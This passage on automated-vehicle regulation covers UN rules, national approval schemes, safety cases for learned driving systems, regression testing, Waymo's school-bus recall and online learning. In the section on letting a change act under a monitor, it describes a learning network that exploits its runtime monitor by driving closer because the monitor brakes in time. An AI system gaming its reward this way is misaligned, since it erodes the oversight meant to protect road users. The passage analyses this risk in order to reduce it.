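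Britain proposed in May 2026 that the guidance ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The proposal allows different methods, including modelling a reference driver and describing the behaviour expected of a careful driver, such as slowing down beside a parked school bus.

The choice of reference driver can determine whether an automated car passes. At 20 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 44 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 59 metres. If a load falls onto the road 50 metres ahead, only the first driver can stop in time. An automated car that hits the load would fail if judged against the first driver, but could pass if the second were the reference.

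The British proposal usefully makes the choices behind the reference driver visible, but it doesn't settle which reaction time that driver should have. Two authorities could therefore reach different verdicts on the same car. For now, the assessor has to treat the reference driver as a claim that needs its own evidence.

### When the rules take effect, and the next phase

Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object to the text the United Nations sent them. The guidance may not come out until March, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

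GTR 26 has no common starting date for vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of a global regulation into its own law. A country that decides it can't do so notifies WP.29 in writing, with its reasons.

The drafting group has asked to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the target for intermediate drafts is January 2028, and final drafts are due by January 2029 at the latest. The group's list of topics includes the safety case requirements themselves, in-service reporting, remote assistance, a common vocabulary for describing ODDs, the thresholds at which a software update matters, and mutual recognition of approvals. This list supports the FIA's view that the adopted rules are the start of a framework that will have to develop,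 not final proof that the technology is safe.

### Approval in the EU, Britain, the United States and China

| | Who decides before sale | Place of the UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Regulation No. 185, once EU law takes it up |
| Britain | An approval authority, and ministers for the right to drive itself | Regulation No. 185, beside a national authorisation scheme |
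| United States | The manufacturer | GTR 26, if NHTSA adopts any of it |
| China | The government, under a mandatory standard | A national standard based on the draft of GTR 26 |

EU law incorporates UN vehicle regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, so a manufacturer will have to check how these relate to the UN regulations.

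Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, ministers decide separately whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN wording. The government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

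In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews. It wants NHTSA to evaluate safety cases or require independent experts to do so, and it wants vehicles to keep meeting existing federal standards. The concern is justified because the benefit of a safety case depends largely on somebody outside the company reading it.

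China published its standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types with level 3 or level 4 systems from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the UN draft but are more detailed. For example, if the person in a level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the system must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. A tester can check that requirement in an afternoon. The UN approach relies more on the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe, which suits unusual designs better but demands much more from the assessor.

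### A safety case for a model that follows instructions

SimLingo is a research model that combines vision, language and action. It drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera, can comment on what it is doing, and accepts instructions in plain language. Accepting instructions creates a hazard that other driving systems don't have, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

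In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for driving systems that use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. They listed five functions of the model, such as reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they asked what would happen if a function failed and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless.

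From this they made two reusable argument patterns, one with the goal that the model rejects dangerous instructions and the other with the goal that it accepts suitable ones. Both are needed, because a model that refused every instruction would meet the first goal but fail the second.

The top goal of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context boxes restrict this claim to the simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Simulated drives can support the claim within those limits, but they can't show that the model would reject a dangerous instruction in a real car. Quoting the top goal without its context would make a far wider claim.

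The nine situations are also broad. The same situation includes "overtake" on an empty straight road, where it is a reasonable instruction, and before a bend, where it is dangerous. Yu and colleagues recognise that safety depends on context and that somebody has to label each instruction as safe or dangerous. They leave to future work ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading ones, and conflicts between instructions and the model's sensor input. Those may well be the cases where such a model is most likely to fail. The work is best read as a good list of the evidence a developer would need.

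### Assurance 2.0 and Wayve's end-to-end system

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a system from the British company Wayve that is much closer to use on public roads. AV2.0 uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. One of the researchers works at Wayve.

They wanted a template that would leave nothing out, so they divided the case in three steps. The first separates requirements, testing and the period after release. The second splits these into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. The third looks at five factors in each stage: people, tools, methods, materials and the organisation around them. Each factor also needs a claim that somebody has measured its quality, which gives

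15 × 5 × 2 = 150

parts, before anyone adds a single counter-argument. The team keeps them in spreadsheets, because a diagram of that size would be hard to draw and harder to read.

The published extracts cover requirements documents, test staff and monitoring methods. For a test manager, the evidence is a CV, and the measurement is a report confirming suitable qualifications and experience. For monitoring, the evidence is a documented procedure and an audit of it. Such records can support a claim that competent people followed a sensible process. The extracts list types of document but no test results, so they can't support a claim that AV2.0 brakes for pedestrians.

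A more basic weakness lies near the top of the tree, where Chen and colleagues replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. They justify this with a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end system, most of the difficulty is in proving that side claim. Nobody has written complete requirements for driving in open traffic, and dividing the work into 150 parts doesn't show that someone has thought of every hazard.

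Chen and colleagues say that their measures are mostly qualitative and not sufficient for complex evidence. They cite a scoring method for training data as one step towards quantitative measures. The template should still help a developer notice gaps, for example that nobody has checked the tools used to set up the tests. AMLAS, the York method for learned components, is stronger on the network and its data but covers less of the organisation, so a developer could reasonably use it alongside the template.

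### An assessor's questions

An assessor can save time by asking the questions in an order that exposes fatal problems early:

1. Does the evidence come from the software that will be in the car?
2. What exactly is the top claim, and on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather does it apply?
3. Which hazards did the team consider, and how did it look for others?
4. At each step, could all the smaller claims be true and the larger one still be false?
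5. Would the evidence have looked different if the claim were false?
6. Which assumptions does the case depend on, and who has tested them?
7. Who looked for counter-arguments, and what happened to the ones they found?
8. Can the assessor repeat some of the tests?

The fifth question is easy to overlook. Suppose the shuttle's network had passed a test of 50 encounters. A poor network that missed 1 person in 100 would pass that test about 60% of the time, so a pass would hardly distinguish it from a good one. The same poor network would have almost no chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss.

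### Signs of a weak case

The quickest problem to find is evidence from a different software version than the one the car will run. A test report may cover release 12 when the car will run release 14, or the full-size network when the car will use a compressed one. The assessor can ask for every test record to include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the software file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software in the car. If they differ, the manufacturer needs a separate argument for why the test result still applies.

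Untested assumptions are easy to miss because they tend to appear in side claims and context boxes. The weakest point in the shuttle's safety case was the statement "The encounters are typical of the district", which looks like a formality. It helps to pick the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false and ask to see how it was tested.

A claim can also be broader than the tests behind it. A team that tested in daylight may write "in urban traffic" without mentioning daylight, and later summaries may drop more conditions. The assessor can check for this by listing the conditions in the test records before reading the claim.

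An authority's own assessor lacks the means to check the safety case, and this is the hardest problem for the authority to admit. Examining a case with 150 parts at one part per working day takes about seven months. An assessor who has time for only ten parts, chosen at random, has a 1 in 15 chance of finding a fatal flaw in a single part. Choosing the riskiest parts improves the odds, but only if the assessor knows enough about neural networks to recognise them. The assessor may also need the manufacturer's data and simulator, and enough computing power to run them.

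When Switzerland asked whether certain provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, Britain's representative said they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Under mutual recognition, one under-equipped authority could therefore let a weak safety case through for many countries.

### Confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that the people writing them set out to prove what they already want to believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that a team told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. She says hazard analysis should instead start from how the system could hurt someone. Chen and colleagues cite a related paper of Leveson's and add that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

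In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. A developer whose vehicles have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same assumption about a new software release.

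Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that defeaters make the team search for reasons why the car might be unsafe, and that its confidence should come from having removed those reasons. This can work, as in the shuttle example, where a doubt about winter led to a lower speed. But a team can choose defeaters it knows how to answer. The published worksheets for AV2.0 have columns for claims, evidence and measurements but none for defeaters, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 hasn't solved in practice.

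A long list of doubts is therefore a better sign than a short one. A safety case with 40 recorded counter-arguments, two of them still open, probably reflects a more serious search than one with only three, each answered in a sentence. Manufacturers will be reluctant to submit the longer list if authorities treat every open doubt as a reason to refuse approval.

Another reply to critics of safety cases is that the alternatives are no better. Fixed tests are less open to wishful argument, but developers can train for them, and nobody can write enough of them to cover open traffic. People can fill in a checklist as complacently as they write a safety case. This reply is fair, but it only justifies safety cases that someone independent challenges. Because SMIRK's developers published its whole safety case, outsiders can see that its written limit differs from the one in its test results.

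An authority can also measure how well its reviewers resist the bias. It could plant 20 realistic errors in a copy of a safety case, such as a wrong software version or a missing condition, without telling the reviewers where they are. If the reviewers find 14 of the planted errors and 35 genuine ones, they are catching about 70% of errors, and roughly 15 genuine errors remain. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the genuine ones, the true catch rate is lower and more errors remain.

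## Watching vehicles in service and re-verifying every change

A safety case describes one software release, and a developer that uses fleet learning may replace that release within weeks. Each time, the team has to find out what the old version got wrong on the road and show that the new version hasn't made anything else worse.

### One cycle of fleet learning

Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a bicycle towing a child trailer, but nobody is hurt. The developer uses the event to update the driving system in five steps.

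1. **Recording.** The car continuously overwrites its recent sensor data and saves a clip when a trigger fires. Hard braking is a common trigger. A well-known study of 100 instrumented cars used a limit of 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s².
2. **Selection.** One clip is too little to train on, so engineers search the fleet's recordings for other trailers, including ones that the cars handled well, and people label them. Mobile bandwidth is limited, so the cars send short clips or processed data instead of everything their sensors record.
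3. **Retraining.** Developers add the new clips to the old training data and train the network again. If they used only the trailer clips, the weights would shift to suit trailers, and the network could lose skills it already had. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.
4. **Comparison.** The old and new versions drive the same scenarios in simulation. The new version may also run in "shadow mode", where it plans paths in cars on the road while the old version keeps control.
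5. **Staged release.** A few cars get the update first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.

A trigger detects only the kinds of event its designers thought of. If a car drives smoothly past something it should have stopped for, a hard-braking trigger saves no clip.

A staged release limits how many people a bad update can endanger, but it verifies very little. At the rate Waymo's fleet drove in spring 2026, 1% of the cars would cover about 39,000 miles in a week. If a particular fault doesn't appear in that week, the calculation used for miles without a death rules out only rates above one in 13,000 miles. That is enough to catch a gross error, but not one that appears twice a year in each city.

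### How retraining breaks something that worked

In the toy braking system, a correction for a roadside post weakened the response to a pedestrian because both depended on the same weight. An update can also cause harm through a part of the software that it did not change.

Suppose a car's planner has a fixed rule to move out of a bus's way when a prediction network gives a probability above 50% that the bus is trying to get past. For a school bus standing at the kerb, the network gives 30%, so the car stays where it is. Developers then retrain the network, and it becomes better at recognising buses that are about to pull out, but it now gives 60% for the standing school bus. The car therefore drives off while children are boarding, even though the rule hasn't changed and the network scores higher in its own tests.

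A *regression test* looks for this kind of damage by checking that whatever worked in the old version still works in the new one. It has to run on the complete driving system, since a test of the prediction network alone would show an improvement. These results are invented:

| Scenarios | Number | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 100 | 1 | 25 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 199 | 125 |
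| All | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

Comparing the versions scenario by scenario shows that the update fixed 90 failures but introduced 40 new ones, 24 of which involve school buses. A team that looked only at the bottom row would see total failures fall by a quarter and would release the update.

The test can find this only if the library contains enough school bus scenarios. With five instead of 100, a version that fails a quarter of such scenarios would still pass all five 24% of the time. With 20, it would pass them all only 0.3% of the time.

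Some of the 40 new failures may be due to chance, because driving software doesn't always react the same way in the same scenario. The team can measure this by running the old version twice. If ten scenarios that it passed the first time fail the second time, about ten of the 40 could be due to chance. But chance failures should be scattered over the whole library, so chance is unlikely to explain 24 in one small group.

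A workable rule, set before the results are in, might be that no group of dangerous scenarios may get worse and that somebody must explain every new failure. The update in the table would have to wait under that rule. A rule that no single scenario may get worse would block nearly every release, including the one that fixes the trailer problem.

### Indicators that warn before a crash

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that an update has gone wrong, so developers also track events that tend to precede them.

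| Indicator | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|
| Hard braking per 1,000 miles | Late detection, or needless braking |
| Traffic violations per encounter | The car no longer follows a rule that it used to follow |
| Monitor interventions per 1,000 miles | The learned component proposes worse paths |
| Requests for remote help per 1,000 miles | The software can't classify what is in front of it |
| Unfamiliar inputs per 1,000 miles | The roads have changed since training |

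A sharp drop in requests for remote help after an update can also be a bad sign. The software may have improved, or it may now assign high confidence to its interpretation of scenes it still gets wrong.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes one of them on average. In the week after an update, it wrongly passes five. At the old rate, five or more violations would occur in only about 0.4% of weeks, so a single week is enough to justify an investigation. If one violation in 100 led to a collision, the first collision at the new rate would take 20 weeks on average.

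At this level, a developer that tracks 100 such indicators would get a false alarm roughly every three weeks, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than stop the fleet.

The number of encounters matters as much as the number of violations. In December 2025, the US road safety agency NHTSA asked Waymo for both in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The request is a good practical list of what a developer should be able to retrieve. For each incident, NHTSA wanted the software version, precise enough to identify individual updates, and the time of any request for remote help. It also wanted video beginning at least 30 seconds before the violation, with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. Beyond the incidents, it asked for every relevant test with its results, and every relevant design change made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days.

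A developer that doesn't log the software version with each event can't tell whether an update caused it.

### What manufacturers must report

Mandatory reporting in the United States focuses on crashes. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the child had minor injuries. The company informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

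Crash reporting can miss a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anybody. Media reports prompted NHTSA's school-bus investigation, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An authority that wants early warning therefore needs reports of some events that cause no damage.

The UN rules for automated driving go further and require reports on critical occurrences and on wider trends. The draft guidance of May 2026 contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These thresholds need to be low enough that the authority hears about a problem before somebody is hurt, but high enough that important reports are not lost among thousands of trivial ones.

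Manufacturers' monitoring doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with an individual car. IAMTS and CITA, two international associations for vehicle testing and inspection, distinguish this monitoring from regular roadworthiness inspections, which are the owner's responsibility (*Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime*, 2023). Fleet statistics may show that an update made every car worse at detecting cyclists, but they are less likely to reveal that one car's camera has been crooked since a windscreen repair.

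### When an update needs fresh approval

In countries with type approval, some updates also need an authority's consent. The governing rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, came into force in January 2021 and covers software updates to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. It applies to updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, as the software company itemis explains.

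The regulation works mainly through audits. The manufacturer needs a *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for planning, checking, documenting and distributing updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval authority VCA, says this requires a very different approach from conventional regulations. An auditor examines how the company handles updates in general and does not check whether a particular update makes the car brake later.

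For each update, the manufacturer has to ask whether it affects a system that has type approval. The answer leads to one of two routes:

1. If the update doesn't affect an approved system, the manufacturer records its reasons and may release the update. New voices for the navigation system would follow this route.
2. If it does, the manufacturer goes to the approval authority. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the car maker Stellantis, gives the result as an extension of the existing approval or a new one.

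Each approved system that may receive updates has an identification number, the RXSWIN, which identifies the configuration of its approval-relevant software. An inspector can use this number to check whether a car has the software the authority approved. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer can omit the number for a system only if it plans no updates to that system.

For a neural network, the difficult step is deciding what "affects" means. The size of a software change is a poor guide, because retraining may alter every weight yet leave the driving almost unchanged, while changing one number in a configuration file could double the stopping distance. A retrained network clearly belongs on the second route if it steers or brakes, which was GRVA's view in 2022. A network that only draws nearby cars on a display may not belong there, unless another function relies on its output.

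The manufacturer makes this assessment first, so an authority may never examine an update that the manufacturer has judged irrelevant. An authority that does examine an update may still miss a regression. If the application describes "improved prediction of other road users", an assessor who runs the usual tests may see only improvements.

Update thresholds are on the agenda for revising the UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For learned systems, it would be better to base the threshold for fresh approval on changes in behaviour than on how much code changed. For instance, an update might need fresh approval if the car performed worse in any group of safety scenarios, or if its stopping distance differed from the approved version's by more than a set amount.

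### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this rule more often after a software release. The main official account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

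| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then moves on before the stop arm has retracted |
| October | Engineers analyse an increase in such events and identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
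| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem before the August release. After it, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

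This is a regression like the one in the invented example. After the developers changed how the software predicted intentions, an existing feature produced dangerous behaviour. The filing doesn't state whether the change came from retraining or new hand-written code, so it is evidence about updates in general more than about neural networks.

Waymo's monitoring worked reasonably well. It found the 22 September event without relying on a police citation, and engineers had a fix on the first cars 44 days later. The tests before the August release evidently did not catch the fault. They may have included too few such encounters or measured the wrong thing, such as whether the car stopped but not whether it stayed stopped.

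After the fix, the software no longer prioritises clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. The release also contained other improvements to driving around stopped school buses. The filing describes Waymo's checks only as "successful validation" and gives no scenarios, number of tests or pass mark, so an outsider can't judge from it how thorough the checks were.

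The fault caused no collisions, according to the filing, but some encounters were alarming. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a car in Austin, Texas, that stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing the street.

### The violations after the fix

TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, five of them after a letter that Waymo sent on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Stronger evidence comes from the district's later statement to CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

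Waymo's filing gives a lower figure of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo counted only citations it linked to this fault, whereas the district counted violations whatever their cause. The difference matters because a fix for one cause can work perfectly without preventing violations from other causes.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows another cause. According to a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

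Here the car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A regression test of the driving software alone would have passed. To catch this failure, testers would have to include the remote assistants, the pictures they see and the time they have to reply. They would also have to ask whether one person's answer should be enough to override flashing red lights.

The district had asked for a simpler safeguard: that Waymo stop driving during the hours when pupils get on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers.

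Waymo chose differently in two recalls in 2026. When its cars risked driving into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on new software, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving when its cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, until an update was ready. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) takes effect quickly and needs no new evidence about the network. It would have been a sensible precaution around school buses too, at least until the fix had a track record, although Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours.

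On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every car had the fix. It keeps the total number confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a summary of the filing by the news site Bot Mutiny. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

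Even if most incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate could have fallen. The first known event was only eight weeks before the end of the rollout, while the period after the rollout could be as long as 50 weeks. If there were 16 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the next 50, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.5. School holidays and the size of the fleet also affect the count. Comparing violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix would settle the matter. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in 2025, but it isn't public.

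A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. According to the public record, violations continued after the fix, and at least one of them had a different immediate cause. Nobody outside Waymo and the authorities can say how much the fix helped.

### Checking a learned change inside the car

If Waymo's cars had learned online, each would have had to check its own changes before using them.

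In this kind of runtime verification, the car stores the changed network as a candidate while the old one keeps driving. It switches only if the candidate passes every check, and it keeps the old weights so that it can switch back.

The checks could include replaying stored scenarios. If the car is parked for eight hours a night and its computer can simulate scenarios only in real time, it can run 1,440 scenarios of 20 seconds each night. Even a candidate that passes them all has ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 480. A developer can run many thousands of scenarios in parallel in a data centre and have people study the failures.

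Mathematical proofs would be stronger, but they are not feasible for a whole driving network because the tools can barely handle a small simulated braking controller.

The number of changes is a further problem, even with a very good check. Suppose 1% of learned changes are harmful and the check catches 99.9% of these. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each change once a night, a harmful change would get through about every ten days, affecting 36 or 37 cars a year. With the same odds, a developer that releases four updates a year to the whole fleet would expect 0.4 affected cars a year, even though a bad update would reach all 10,000 at once. The fleet that learns online would have about 90 times as many affected cars because each car changes that much more often.

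### Letting a change act under a monitor

The alternative is to let the change take effect at once and rely on a runtime monitor and a backup controller to prevent harm. This avoids the nightly test but depends more on the monitor than a frozen system does.

A learning network can come to rely on its monitor. Suppose it earns rewards for short journey times, and the monitor brakes whenever the car gets too close to the one ahead. The network may learn that driving close carries no penalty, because the monitor brakes in time. If the monitor at first has to step in once every 1,000 miles and fails 1 time in 100, the car is left unprotected once every 100,000 miles. If the network learns to drive so close that the monitor has to step in every mile, the car is left unprotected once every 100 miles, even though the monitor's failure rate hasn't changed.

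A developer can reduce the danger by penalising every intervention during learning. The car should also count interventions and return to the approved weights if their rate exceeds the one the authority accepted. Neither measure helps with hazards that the monitor can't detect.

The arrangement makes most sense when the learned part has a small job inside a conventional system. For instance, a conventional planner could produce several safe paths, and the learned part could choose the one the car's passengers find most comfortable. The car would gain much less from learning, but a bad choice would also do much less harm.

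### Prototypes of online learning

OLAF, a research project at the technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, takes a similar approach to dangerous situations. The university says it aims to calculate "de-escalation" manoeuvres, which make a critical situation less dangerous. The system receives a compact description of the traffic around the car, from simulation or from lidar, cameras and motion sensors. It learns which action a human driver took to keep the danger low, on the assumption that similar situations call for similar reactions. The design combines offline and online learning in a hierarchy.

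The learned part decides on a manoeuvre, and a conventional, model-based planner turns this decision into steering and pedal positions. The planner can reject a path that the car can't physically follow, but it may not be able to detect that swerving was the wrong decision. The project also aims to support level 4 driving, but a driverless car has no driver to learn from. It would have to learn from other road users, whose intentions and mistakes are harder to identify.

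THI's description of this design includes no measured results. Results from two older experiments in real vehicles show what online learning can do under favourable conditions.

In 2018, the British company Wayve had a car learn to follow a lane on a short private road, using reinforcement learning and one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before its safety driver had to take over. The car learned to follow the lane in less than an hour, using only its onboard computer. But it learned by making mistakes that the safety driver had to stop, and a car without a safety driver has nobody to intervene before it hits something.

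A year later, a team at ETH Zurich reported on a full-size driverless race car that learned as it drove. The car started with a simple physical model of how it moves and used its measurements to correct the model's errors, keeping only 300 data points at a time. Lap times fell by 10%, and the controller left a margin for the remaining uncertainty. This is much closer to something an authority could assess, because the car learned how it responds to its controls, which it can measure directly a moment later. It did not have to learn what a pedestrian looks like, and it had the track to itself.

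In safety-critical functions, online learning is therefore more promising for correcting a model of tyres and steering than for perception or decisions in traffic, particularly if the developer sets fixed limits on the correction. For perception and traffic decisions, the car still lacks a reliable source of right answers and an agreed measure of safe driving. The manufacturer would also have to store each car's weights every night to answer a request like NHTSA's for the software version in each incident.

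Researchers could begin to gather the missing evidence by letting a number of cars learn in ordinary traffic with safety drivers on board. Every week, they would test each car's weights on the same large set of scenarios. They would also introduce harmful changes on purpose to see whether the car's own check rejects them. The check would have to reject about 3,000 such changes without a miss before researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the changes would have to resemble the harmful ones that real learning produces.
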